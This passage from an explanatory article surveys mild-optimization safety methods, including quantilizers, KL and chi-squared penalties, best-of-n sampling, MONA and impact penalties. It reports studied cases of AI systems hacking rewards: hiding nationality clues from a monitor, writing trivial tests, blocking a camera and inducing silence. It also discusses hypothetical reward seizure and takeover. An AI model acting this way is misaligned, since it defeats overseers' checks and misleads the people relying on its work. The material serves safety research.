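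Taylor's own counterexample is an AI that buys or sells one share every minute. Another computer records each purchase as 0 and each sale as 1, and after a million minutes it runs the string of digits as a program. One particular string would launch a dangerous AI. The base distribution gives buying and selling a probability of one half each, so an AI that made exactly the trades in that string would never exceed twice the base probability on any single trade. Taylor didn't expect an AI that quantilized each trade separately to produce the string, but a limit on individual choices doesn't exclude it.

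In 2018 Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, worked out a version for agents whose actions change the state of the world. It assumes that hidden harm depends on which states the agent visits, and that this harm averages at most η when the agent follows the base policy. The agent then maximises

expected reward − η × max<sub>s</sub> (Z<sub>π</sub>(s) / Z<sub>σ</sub>(s))

Here Z<sub>π</sub>(s) is the share of time that the agent's policy spends in state s, with later steps counting for less, and Z<sub>σ</sub>(s) is the same share for the base policy. The agent therefore loses reward according to the state it overvisits most. Kosoy proved that a computer can find the best policy in polynomial time, so quantilizing a long sequence need not be much harder than maximising over it. But the formula covers the borderline rulings only if the state includes a count of earlier ones, and designers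 who thought to include that count would already have suspected the loophole.

### Harm through carelessness

A quantilizer does not separately check whether an action is dangerous. If it can predict that one of two equally popular sterilisers will leak toxic gas, it will still buy that one as often as the other, unless the leak lowers the proxy score.

Selecting for high scores can also remove precautions that people would have taken. Suppose half of managers test a new disinfectant for allergic reactions before using it, and the other half skip the test and get results sooner. If the score rewards speed, the top quarter contains only managers who skipped the test, so the agent never tests. If only untested disinfectants cause reactions, patients suffer twice as many reactions as they would under ordinary managers, which is well within the fourfold limit.

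Randomness does not protect against accidents of this kind. Everitt and colleagues point out that randomising would not help if the false rewards were there purely by chance.

The bound is also weak if ordinary behaviour does a lot of harm that equally large benefits offset. Suppose half of all ordinary plans do 1,000 points of good and the other half do 1,000 points of harm, through long chains of consequences that people can't trace. The average effect is zero, but the expected harm is 500 points. For a quantilizer with q = 0.25, the bound is four times that, or 2,000 points. No plan does more than 1,000 points of harm, so the bound would let the quantilizer choose a harmful plan every time. In *When to use quantilization*, Carey argues that large hidden effects in both directions are the right assumption for a fully general, autonomous task. Quantilizing therefore suits narrower tasks,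 where some plans are fairly common among people and also much better than average.

### Results that people rarely achieve

Suppose one research plan in a billion would cure a disease, and these plans score highest. To choose one reliably, a quantilizer needs q to be about one in a billion, so its expected harm can be up to a billion times that of the base distribution. If one plan in 100 billion would score just as well but cause a pandemic, the bound permits a 1% chance of choosing such a plan. If such plans were as common as cures, the bound would give no protection. Safety therefore depends on the ratio of disasters to successes in the base distribution, and for a task that nobody has accomplished, designers have no record to estimate that ratio from.

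Yudkowsky made the related objection that a quantilizer would tend to fall short of good long-term outcomes if they are very improbable given the current situation. Carey applied similar reasoning to language models in *RyanCarey's Shortform* (2021). A model that imitates human text resembles a quantilizer whose q is the probability that a person would have written the prompt. This probability is so low that the guarantee is very weak.

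A critic on LessWrong argued that, up to a small constant, a quantilizer with q = 2<sup>−n</sup> performs as well as a perfect optimiser that can output only n bits. The critic considered quantilizers a failure because MIRI's researchers had already judged that restricting an AI's output was an unsatisfactory way to control it. But the argument assumes a base distribution that favours plans with short descriptions, and readers replied that a quantilizer's safety and capability depend on its base distribution. Choosing between four plans that competent managers might have proposed is quite different from choosing between four arbitrary computer programs.

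Stuart Armstrong suggested making good results more common instead of selecting harder for them. For an AI that has to make one paperclip, designers would cap the score at one and leave suitable tools within reach, so that many safe plans came close to the maximum. In the hospital, a cap of 60 points would give full marks to hand-washing, sterilisers and all three loopholes. If the agent broke ties in proportion to base probability, it would choose a loophole 2.2% of the time, however small q was. The cap loses some of the benefit of sterilisers, because the agent no longer prefers them to hand-washing. It also fails if closing the ward would reach 60 points slightly more reliably than hand-washing, since closure would then rank first again.

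### Setting q from a measured error

Alignment researcher Jeremy Gillen proposed in 2023 that designers calculate q instead of guessing it. They would compare the proxy with the true value on plans not used to design the proxy, then use a statistical inequality to turn the average error into a limit that probably holds for the whole base distribution. This limit can serve as k, the bound on average hidden cost in Carey's guarantee, so a more accurate proxy allows a smaller q.

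When harms are rare, establishing the limit takes many audits. Hidden costs in the original hospital table range from 0 to 598 points and average about 4.2. If designers audited 1,000 random plans, they could use Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical tool, to conclude with 95% confidence only that the true average was no more than about 23 points above the audited one. That would put k at about 27, and at q = 0.25 the possible hidden cost would be 109 points, more than the score of any plan. Reducing the margin to 1 point would take about 536,000 audits. A sharper inequality would need only about 7,000 if designers knew how widely the costs vary, but that variation also depends mainly on the rare cases. Both calculations require a known maximum cost, and nobody knows the maximum cost of a catastrophe.

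A more basic objection is that the limit applies only to the distribution and conditions that the designers sampled. The factor of 1/q covers the move from typical plans to high-scoring ones, but a new disease or records system can change the results of the same ordinary plans, and last year's audit doesn't cover that. Ambitious work is likely to bring more such changes. Gillen suggested that the agent could become less certain of a plan's value the further its outcome was from the training data, and argued that uncertainty generalises more easily than human values do. That is plausible, but the designers then depend on a measure of distance, which can have gaps like any other measure.

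Gillen also analysed agents that represent a plan's value as a range of possibilities. Under some error limits, the best rule for such an agent drops the top of the ranking, where the estimates are too noisy. Discarding the top 2% would remove every loophole in the original hospital, but it would also remove a real breakthrough in a hospital where the breakthrough was the rarest high-scoring plan.

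Later in 2023, a research team asked why an agent needs such rules. If its beliefs about the proxy's errors were correct, it could discount suspicious scores and maximise what was left. In one of the team's examples, the errors vary so much in size that the best plans have only modest scores, and the highest-scoring plans are on average no better than a random plan. But if the agent's beliefs about the errors are wrong, it is maximising a proxy again. The team saw this as a reason to consider milder optimisers and left the tests for future work.

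Readers of Gillen's proposal raised two further concerns. One pointed out that almost any way of restraining an optimiser is ideal under some assumption about errors, so the question is which assumption fits the world. Another expected designers to be repeatedly tempted to allow slightly more optimisation, and to discover the danger point only after passing it. Gillen hoped that a calculated q would be harder to tamper with than one chosen by hand.

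### Building a successor

Yudkowsky thought the most important thing about quantilizers was that they are less prone than satisficers to turn themselves into maximisers or build one. This advantage depends on how often people in the base distribution build or use one. Suppose that unrestricted optimisers have become ordinary office software, that 10% of managers would use one, and that doing so gets the highest score. A quantilizer with q = 0.25 then delegates to an optimiser 40% of the time, and one with q = 0.1 always does. A base distribution learned from AI engineers would be especially risky, because building optimisers is part of their job.

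It doesn't help much if people are just as likely to build a mild successor as a maximiser. If a quantilizer and a maximiser have the same base probability, the maximiser will usually rank higher because it will earn the higher proxy score.

A line of successors can also go wrong when every member is a quantilizer. Suppose designers train each generation to imitate the one before and then to select from the top quarter of that behaviour. The third generation can be as much as 64 times as likely as the original people to choose a given plan, and the tenth as much as about a million times as likely. Designers could avoid this by using the original human distribution as the base for every generation, but the agents would then gain nothing from their predecessors' progress.

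Gillen accepted that a quantilizer might build a maximiser or modify itself into one, and suggested using attainable utility to penalise plans that gained much more power than expected. This penalty would bring back the problem of Armstrong's subagents, which can gain power without raising their builder's measured abilities. One reader replied that quantilizing agents can be stable, citing then-unpublished work by Alex Appel.

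## Mild optimization in the training of language models

A language model provides a ready-made base distribution. It assigns a probability to every possible reply to a prompt, and developers can sample as many replies as their compute allows. Two common techniques, best-of-n sampling and the KL penalty, use the model as a reference to limit how far a search for high scores can go. Both are practical methods related to quantilization.

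The proxy score usually comes from a reward model, a second model trained on human comparisons to predict which of two replies people would prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train the language model to write replies that the reward model scores highly.

### Best-of-n sampling

In best-of-n sampling, a program draws n replies from the reference model, scores each with a reward model and returns the one with the highest score. The more replies the program draws, the more likely it is to return one that the reward model has overrated. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this effect to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

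Best-of-n sampling can return a reply only if it is among the n draws, and the chance of that is at most n times the reply's base probability. This cap holds however high the reply scores, and it is the same as the cap for a quantilizer with q = 1/n.

Suppose the hospital agent draws four plans from the base distribution and picks the highest-scoring one. It chooses a loophole 7.8% of the time, almost the same as the 8% for a quantilizer with q = 0.25. But it buys sterilisers only 61% of the time, compared with 92% for the quantilizer, because often none of the four plans includes them.

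### The KL penalty

The KL penalty works during training. KL divergence measures how far the trained model π has moved from the reference model π<sub>0</sub>. It is the average, over the trained model's own replies, of the natural logarithm of π(y)/π<sub>0</sub>(y), and its unit is the nat. Training then maximises

expected proxy score − β × KL(π; π<sub>0</sub>)

At the optimum, moving a little probability from one reply to another can't raise the total. This requires r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π<sub>0</sub>(y)) to be the same for every reply y, where r(y) is the proxy score. Solving for π gives

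π(y) = π<sub>0</sub>(y) × e<sup>r(y)/β</sup> / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives this formula and describes it as an exponential tilt of the reference model. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the same formula as an update on evidence, with the reference model as the prior belief.

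The tilt has no fixed cap. Each additional β points of score multiplies a plan's odds by about 2.7, so a high enough score can outweigh any base probability. On the hospital table with β = 10, the optimal policy buys sterilisers 38.5% of the time, improves hand-washing 24.3% of the time and chooses a loophole 37.2% of the time.

| Method | Chance of a harmful plan | Expected proxy score | Expected true value |
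|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Best of 2 | 4.0% | 66.9 | 58.6 |
| Best of 4 | 7.8% | 72.1 | 55.9 |
| Best of 10 | 18.3% | 78.5 | 40.4 |
| Best of 100 | 86.7% | 96.3 | −82.0 |
| KL penalty, β = 50 | 4.2% | 64.4 | 55.6 |
| KL penalty, β = 20 | 11.0% | 69.8 | 46.7 |
| KL penalty, β = 10 | 37.2% | 80.4 | 2.0 |
| KL penalty, β = 5 | 90.7% | 97.0 | −94.1 |

Suppose a fault in the score gives 300 points instead of 98 to the contractor who hides cases. With β = 10, the KL optimum hires that contractor all but about one in ten million times. A quantilizer with q = 0.25 still does so 0.4% of the time, and so does best-of-4, because both use only the order of the scores. Limiting the range of scores would restore a cap on how much a plan's probability can rise. If every score lies between 0 and 100, the cap is a factor of e<sup>100/β</sup>, which is about 7 at β = 50 but about 22,000 at β = 10.

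For the same reason, two models equally far from the reference can differ greatly in safety. Wahi cites a proof that best-of-n sampling moves at most ln n − (n − 1)/n nats from the reference, or about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. If the reference model gives a certain reply once in a million samples, best-of-1,000 gives it at most once in a thousand prompts, but a model trained to stay within 5.9 nats of the reference could give it nearly half the time.

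### How true quality rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as optimization continues. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) in place of people and treated its score as the true, or "gold", score. They labeled 100,000 pairs of replies with this model and trained smaller proxy reward models on most of those labels. They then optimized a language model against each proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning.

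The gold score rose at first and then fell, even as the proxy score kept rising. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they fitted the gold score with

best-of-n: d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × ln d)

where a and b are constants that depend on the proxy and differ between the two methods. By the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and is back to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. By the second, it is back at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

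Larger proxies and more data gave better gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimization than a smaller one, and its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the amount of data. Developers therefore couldn't use these results to calculate how much optimization a given set of human comparisons would support.

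In these experiments, the KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. At a given distance from the reference model, the gold score was about the same with and without a penalty, while the proxy score was higher with one. The penalty's only effect on the gold score was to make it settle sooner. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their training settings.

The decline also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train directly on preference data, using GPT-4's judgements as a proxy for true quality. Correcting for reply length, which training often inflates because longer replies score better, did not remove the decline and may have made it worse.

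Khalaf and colleagues describe three patterns besides a rise followed by a fall: true quality can improve throughout, decline from the start, or decline and then recover. In the hospital example, best-of-n works best with only two draws.

### Reward errors with heavy tails

How well a KL penalty works also depends on how common extreme errors are. A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values become rare more slowly than exponentially. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the proxy score as the true value plus an error. They prove that if the error is heavy-tailed and the true value isn't, a model can reach an arbitrarily high proxy score with almost no KL divergence from the reference model, while its true value is no higher than the reference model's.

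Suppose the error exceeds t points with probability 1/t<sup>2</sup>. A model can gain at least 10 points on average by producing such errors with probability 10/t. For t = 1,000, this raises their frequency from one in a million to one in a hundred and moves the model about 0.08 nats. For t = 1,000,000, the model moves only about 0.00015 nats for the same gain. If the error instead exceeded t with probability e<sup>−t</sup>, producing such errors with probability 10/t would move the model about 10 nats in both cases.

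If errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, relaxing the KL penalty can raise true value without limit. Kwa and colleagues doubt that errors are independent in practice.

They also analyse an agent that picks at random from everything above a threshold, as a quantilizer does. If the errors are independent and sufficiently heavy-tailed, the average true value of the agent's picks returns to that of the base distribution as the threshold rises.

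To find out which kind of error real reward models make, Kwa and colleagues examined two open models. They used each to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens (word fragments), and used the larger one to score another 16,000 sequences from a chat model. Most of the results looked light-tailed, though the larger model's scores on random text were ambiguous. They also searched directly for text that the larger model would overrate. If 1% of the chat model's responses had been the highest-scoring text they found, the chat model would have moved more than 13 nats from its original distribution and gained a few hundredths of a point of reward.

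This suggests that heavy tails were not a practical problem for those models, but an agent's reward may come from a source with much larger errors, such as profit or a corrupted counter. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents this failure, but bounding the reward would still leave the ordinary hospital loopholes, which all score 100 or less.

### Staying close to an imitation

The KL penalty keeps a model close to its reference, but the reference is only a learned imitation of people. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can make the penalty unreliable. Suppose people never do some harmful thing, but the training data doesn't rule it out, so the imitation gives it a probability of 0.1%. An agent that does it 0.1% of the time has a KL divergence of zero from the imitation and an infinite one from the people.

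Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that assigns weight to every computable explanation of its data, with more to shorter ones. One such explanation is that people behave normally until some unprecedented event happens, and then do whatever earns the most reward. This fits past data as well as the ordinary explanation does, so the imitator must give it some weight. When the event happens, the agent can switch to seeking reward and incur only a one-off KL penalty, whose size depends on how complicated the event and the reward are to describe. More training data rules out particular events as triggers, but simple new events keep happening.

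Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument on Mixtral, an open language model. Their agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, and the unmodified model wrote the student's. The agent earned reward for positive sentiment in the student's replies, as judged by another model. A hard limit kept the agent within 10 or 20 nats of the unmodified model over a 256-token conversation.

An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum score. The agent with 20 nats learned to say nothing, so that the student said nothing either, and it repeatedly earned that half score. It used most of its allowance to start the silence. Maintaining the silence took little more of the allowance because of the model's existing tendency to continue a pattern. The agent with 10 nats did the same less consistently.

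GPT-3.5 compared pairs of conversations and chose the unmodified teacher over the 10-nat agent 84.7% of the time and over the 20-nat agent 88.7% of the time. A 10-nat limit allows an agent to always show a behaviour that the reference model shows in one of 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would respond to a student with repeated silence, so the agent's behaviour probably differed more from that of real teachers than from that of the model imitating them. The harm was slight, and the experiment doesn't test the more alarming part of the theorem, in which an agent waits for a new event and then seizes control of its reward.

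As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that considers several plausible models of human behaviour and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. The imitator uses the remaining probability to ask a person for help. If one of the models is correct, an agent close to this imitator is at least as close to the people it imitates. Nobody knows how to build the ideal version, and Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend substituting a small group of models where a catastrophe is possible.

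### Chi-squared penalties

KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between an action's new and old probabilities. Chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself in the same way, then subtracts 1. If training raises a reply's probability from one in a million to 1%, the ratio is 10,000. That reply contributes about 0.09 to the KL divergence and 100 to the chi-squared divergence.

Under a chi-squared penalty, a plan's probability rises linearly with its score instead of exponentially. On the hospital table, a chi-squared penalty with a weight of 30 and a KL penalty with a weight of 40 both give an expected proxy score of about 65. If the contractor's score rises to 300, the probability of hiring the contractor is 28% under the KL penalty and 0.5% under the chi-squared penalty. The chi-squared penalty still sets no fixed cap, but the error in the score has to be far larger to do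 the same damage.

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) assume that the proxy and the true reward are correlated under ordinary behaviour, and prove a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. The bound rises with the proxy reward and falls as the chi-squared divergence grows. This divergence depends on how often the agent reaches each state and takes each action there, not just on how it chooses actions in a given state.

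The insulin simulation shows why the choice of divergence measure matters. The proxy emphasised the cost of insulin, while the true reward measured the patient's health. An agent could give slightly less insulin each time, which hardly changed its individual choices, and still push the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. The table gives median true rewards over five runs, with the insulin rewards in thousands. In the chatbot test, the two ways of measuring divergence are equivalent, and a larger reward model supplied the true reward.

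| Training | Insulin | Chatbot |
|---|---:|---:|
| No penalty | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| Reference behaviour | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| KL penalty on choices | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared penalty on choices | −74.8 | 16.94 |
| Chi-squared penalty on states and actions | −47.6 | Same as on choices |

All of these penalties did far better than no penalty. In the insulin test, measuring the states the agent reached mattered most, since a KL penalty on the same quantity scored −48.9. For the chatbot, chi-squared beat KL by 0.13, less than the standard deviation of 0.27 among the KL runs. Laidlaw and colleagues also reported the best of several penalty weights, which a developer could not have identified without the true reward, although the chi-squared penalty tended to work over a wider range of weights.

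The idea also works without training. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove that best-of-n eventually gets worse as n grows if it can exploit errors in the reward model. Their alternative draws many replies, then randomly accepts or rejects each one so that the accepted replies follow the optimal distribution under a chi-squared penalty. Extra draws bring the method closer to that distribution instead of favoring ever higher reward scores. On a set of school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell as n grew, while that of the new method did not decline.

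No method can fully compensate for a poor reward model. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the loss compared with a target way of answering is at least a quarter of √(C × ε<sup>2</sup>). Here ε is the reward model's typical error on ordinary replies, and C measures how rare the target's replies are under the reference model. If the reference model gives the target reply once in 100 attempts, C is 100, and a typical error of 0.04 points can cause a loss of at least 0.1 points. Quantilizers have the same difficulty with results that people rarely achieve.

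### Finding the stopping point

All these methods have a setting that controls how hard they optimise. Khalaf and colleagues propose using examples with both proxy and true scores to choose the setting at which true quality peaks. They apply this to best-of-n and to soft best-of-n, which picks at random among the n draws but favours higher scorers. Soft best-of-n can limit the influence of an extreme score, and like best-of-n, it can't make any reply more than n times as likely as it was under the original model.

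Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, extend this approach to several reward and language models at once, using a small set of checked examples to decide how much weight to give each one. They can give a model negative weight if its scores tend to fall as the true scores rise. They report less reward hacking on mathematics and on questions about images.

Their analysis also explains why adding scorers has limited benefits. In a simplified model where scorers are equally good and their errors have a correlation of 0.1, even an unlimited number of them do no better than ten independent ones. If all the hospital's scorers rely on the same falsified records, combining their scores won't expose the contractor.

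Mathematics problems suit these methods because someone can check the answers. In other domains, a small set of checked examples usually won't include a rare loophole, so the loophole won't affect which setting is chosen.

### Rare loopholes, common loopholes and delay

Limits on optimization work best against loopholes that the reference model almost never uses. Best-of-100 uses a one-in-a-million loophole at most once in 10,000 prompts. But the hospital loopholes have a combined base probability of 2%, and best-of-100 selects one of them 87% of the time. Even rare loopholes matter in a heavily used system, because over a million prompts best-of-100 could use the one-in-a-million loophole about 100 times.

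Wahi makes a similar point about distance, arguing that a small change can concentrate a system on an exploit it already uses. In one production system, a revised prompt raised the rate at which an AI judge approved the system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The revision had the system adopt the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not change. Limiting the length of the edit would have done little to prevent this.

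A limit on optimization prevents exploitation, rather than just delaying it, only if it keeps exploitation of a loophole rare however much training or sampling continues. With a fixed n, best-of-n sampling rarely selects an output that exploits a rare loophole on any given prompt, but raising n makes this more likely. Early stopping works only if developers stop training before true quality peaks or soon after, and the proxy score doesn't show when the peak occurs.

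A KL penalty with a fixed weight can appear to prevent exploitation until the search finds a loophole with a much higher score. Cohen and colleagues had this problem with a constant penalty per token. Once the agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty was too small to matter, and when they raised it enough to stop this, the agent never learned anything useful. They used a hard limit on total divergence instead.

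### Rewarding one step at a time

MONA, a training method from Google DeepMind, limits how far ahead an agent is trained to seek reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an early action with the rewards that follow it, so the agent can learn to prepare a later exploit. With MONA, each action earns only an immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action leads to.

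Suppose a hospital agent defines what counts as an infection and then reports the infection rate. Ordinary training would favour a definition so narrow that few cases meet it, because that lowers the reported rate. With MONA, the agent's reward for the definition depends only on how sensible it looks to the overseer.

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three settings. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests that poor code could pass. It got a higher measured reward than the model trained with MONA, but its code did worse on separate, high-quality tests. Both methods used the same rewards, and each was run ten times.

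In the second setting, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then made a decision from the rewritten text. By design, nationality always predicted the correct decision in the data, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide clues to nationality in its wording. In one example, it described the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality almost never flagged the rewritten text. With MONA, the model scored about as well as was possible without using nationality, and changing the applicant's nationality did not affect its performance.

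The third setting was a gridworld in which an agent earned a reward for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, so an agent that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box and collected the reward twice. The MONA agent pushed in one box and stopped. When the researchers trained the agent on rewards from further in the future, it became more likely to block the camera.

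The protection depends on keeping outcomes out of the overseer's estimate. In another version of the loan test, the researchers based the estimate on the decision that a fixed copy of the model then made. The model learned to influence that copy through the tone of its summaries, and nationality again affected the decisions.

MONA does not prevent exploits that take only one step. In the programming experiment, the model could still write code that recognised each test case and returned the expected answer, or write something that misled the overseer into approving it. Developers therefore have to divide the work into steps small enough to judge, which may be difficult with a very capable agent.

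The method also excludes good plans that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a mistake and later recognised as brilliant. Training with MONA would probably not have produced it. They don't recommend the method for current systems, where they consider monitoring and patching sufficient in most cases, but they think much more capable systems may need it. All three tests were small and designed to invite multi-step exploits, so it is still unclear how much MONA reduces performance in ordinary work.

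### Limits in current practice

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) reports that RLHF commonly uses a KL penalty for diverging from the model as it was before reinforcement learning. Many developers also use proximal policy optimization (PPO), a training algorithm that restricts the size of each update. Huang and colleagues write that developers use best-of-n and similar methods throughout the training of leading models. These general descriptions of the field don't establish how strictly any particular laboratory limits its newest models.

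PPO restricts the change from a recent version of the model, not from the original, so many permitted updates can add up to a large change. When Gao and colleagues trained without a KL penalty, the KL divergence from the original model grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

Training has also moved beyond learned reward models. Wang and colleagues' 2026 survey of reward hacking describes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the final answer or runs tests on the code. This avoids some errors of learned reward models, but a model can still receive the full reward by guessing the answer, inventing its reasoning or misusing its tools.

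Exploits persist in practice, as in the 2026 cases at Poolside and OpenAI. Neither case shows what a tighter limit on optimization would have achieved, but the Poolside agents' behaviour suggests that a KL penalty might have done little. Programmers often search the internet for existing solutions, so a model that has learned from their work probably does too. Copying a finished repair from another website would then differ only slightly from its reference model's behaviour.

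## Do these methods remove the pressure or move it?

Yudkowsky's argument has three premises: the search favours any plan that scores well, the domain contains too many plans to list, and the designers can't fully specify what they value. Impact penalties and mild optimization address different premises, so they fail under different conditions.

### What each defence changes

An agent with an impact penalty still searches as hard as before, but now for the plan with the highest proxy score minus penalty. Designers who rely on the penalty assume that no harmful plan combines a high proxy score with a low measured impact. A quantilizer searches less hard, because its fraction q limits how much more likely any plan can become than it is among ordinary plans. This method relies on loopholes being rare among those ordinary plans.

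Domain size affects impact penalties and quantilizers differently. Suppose each harmful, high-scoring plan has a one in 1,000 chance of falling into a gap in the impact measure, independently of the others. With ten such plans, the chance that at least one falls into a gap is about 1%. With 1,000 it is 63%, and with 10,000 it is nearly 100%. One is enough to defeat the penalty, because a maximiser that finds it will choose it every time. Real gaps tend to cover whole families of similar plans, so the chance would rise less smoothly, but it would still rise as the agent thought of more plans. A quantilizer's risk depends on the combined probability of harmful, high-scoring plans under its base distribution, not on how many there are.

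The third premise still applies to both defences. Someone has to decide which changes an impact measure counts. A base distribution reflects values that nobody had to write down, since people seldom do things they find appalling, but it also reflects their shortcuts. Abram Demski doubted that anyone could be confident in either method while the meaning of "do what I want" remained so unclear. It is hard to show that a system won't grossly violate people's preferences without knowing what a preference is.

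### Demski's case for mild optimization

Demski compared the two methods in Turner's forum thread *Best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures?* One of Demski's objections was that both have a setting that trades safety against capability, and both rely on people to keep it close enough to the safe end. Demski would have preferred a theory that identified the best setting, or a method that made systems both safer and more useful. These might be unattainable, though, and a backup plan would still be worth having.

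Demski preferred mild optimization for that backup, partly because the mathematics of quantilization seemed cleaner and so more likely to lead to a theory of the best setting. Carey's way of calculating q from a single estimate supports this view.

Demski mainly argued that an impact measure still allows a great deal of optimization pressure on a metric that isn't quite what people want. Some proposed measures had already failed in the manner of a nearest unblocked strategy. Demski took this as a reason to worry about any new measure, even one with no known fault, because it would leave the source of the problem in place.

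The chemical plant illustrated Demski's other objection, that a slightly wrong penalty can make an objective worse, which no safety measure should risk. A perfect measure would improve a bad objective and make a good one only acceptably worse. With the hospital's flawed measure, a maximiser hires the contractor (true value −500) instead of closing the ward (true value −100).

Quantilization doesn't fully meet that standard either. At q = 0.02, the hospital's quantilizer has an expected true value of −110, slightly worse than the maximiser's −100. But quantilization limits how bad the expected result can get. If hiring the contractor did a hundred times as much harm, the maximiser with the flawed penalty would still hire it every time, while a quantilizer with q = 0.25 would do so once in 250 draws.

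Demski conceded that a mild optimizer might cause a catastrophe through negligence, whereas a low-impact agent would try hard to avoid one. But Demski considered negligence a more tractable problem, and the hospital example shows why that is plausible. When designers ban closing the ward, a maximizer's chance of hiring the contractor goes from zero to 100%. When they remove closure from the base distribution of a quantilizer with q = 0.25, its chance of hiring the contractor only goes from 0.4% to 0.406%, because closure's small probability is spread over all the remaining plans. The quantilizer's expected true value rises from 60.2 to 69.9. Ordinary patches work much better on a mild optimizer because it doesn't move to the nearest loophole when its first choice is blocked. Designers still have to notice the negligent plan before they can remove it.

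### Replies in favour of penalties

Turner's *Reframing Impact* calls quantilizers the most plausible alternative to impact measures but raises several doubts about them. One is that an agent that is already powerful is better placed to cause catastrophes, so a larger share of its plans may be catastrophic. A manager who resets a records system inconveniences one ward, but an agent that runs the records of every hospital in the country could lose them all with the same command. If this greater reach raises the share of catastrophic plans from one in a million to one in a thousand, the limit on the chance of catastrophe for a quantilizer with q = 0.01 rises from one in 10,000 to one in ten. Human behavior is a safe guide only if the same actions have similar effects when the agent takes them.

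Turner also asks where the base distribution comes from, how accurately designers would have to learn it, and how they could count catastrophic plans without defining a catastrophe. Turner thinks defining one requires understanding impact. The quantilizer's bound holds for any nonnegative cost function, so it doesn't depend on that definition. But designers need at least a rough definition to estimate how often ordinary plans are catastrophic, and without that estimate they can't tell whether a given q is safe.

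Another reply is that an imperfect measure may still exclude the largest harms. Suppose the hospital agent could take over the whole region's health service, and that this plan has a proxy score of 101, a true value of −100,000 and a measured impact of 1,000. The agent would choose the takeover if it had no penalty, but with the flawed penalty it would hire the contractor, which still exploits a loophole but does a tiny fraction of the damage. A penalty that only moves the pressure can therefore be worth having if it moves the pressure from catastrophic plans to fraudulent ones.

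This reply depends on the worst plans also being the most conspicuous. Attainable utility preservation gives some reason to expect this, since many catastrophes would require an agent to gain a lot of power. But Armstrong's subagents show how an agent might gain that power without the penalty detecting it. In the original hospital table, the most harmful plan also has the smallest impact of any plan that changes anything.

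A penalty may also be useful for a limited time. Matthew Barnett, who surveyed the possible uses of impact measures, suggested penalising an agent heavily while it is still learning what people want and relaxing the penalty as it gathers evidence. Designers could instead use a penalty only to contain models during testing. Both uses are less demanding than permanently restraining a very capable agent, but a model under test could still find a gap in the penalty if it were capable enough.

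### Using both at once

Yudkowsky regards the two methods as complementary. An agent that only minimised its impact would push that impact as close to zero as it could, and might break the measure by doing so. An agent that only optimised mildly might settle on an easy plan with enormous consequences, such as using self-copying pink nanomachines. An agent with both restraints would look for a plan with fairly low impact and then stop, instead of searching for strange ways to reduce the impact further. Yudkowsky generally advises trying to make each part of a system safe on its own, then assuming that it has a flaw and designing the rest to cope.

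The hospital table allows a rough test. With the flawed measure and λ = 1, the contractor and recoding rank highest, but closing the ward drops below both honest plans. A quantilizer with q = 0.25 that ranks plans by these penalised scores hires the contractor 0.4% of the time, recodes infections 1.6%, buys sterilisers 92% and improves hand-washing 6%. Its expected true value is −2 − 0.8 + 69 + 3.6 = 69.8, compared with 60.2 when it ranks them by the proxy score alone. The whole gain comes from replacing a 6% chance of closing the ward with a 6% chance of better hand-washing.

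| Fraction q | True value, proxy score alone | True value, with the flawed penalty |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0.9 | 60.1 | 60.1 |
| 0.25 | 60.2 | 69.8 |
| 0.1 | 38 | 64.3 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 53.5 |
| 0.02 | −110 | 21.3 |
| 0.005 | −100 | −140 |
| Maximiser | −100 | −500 |

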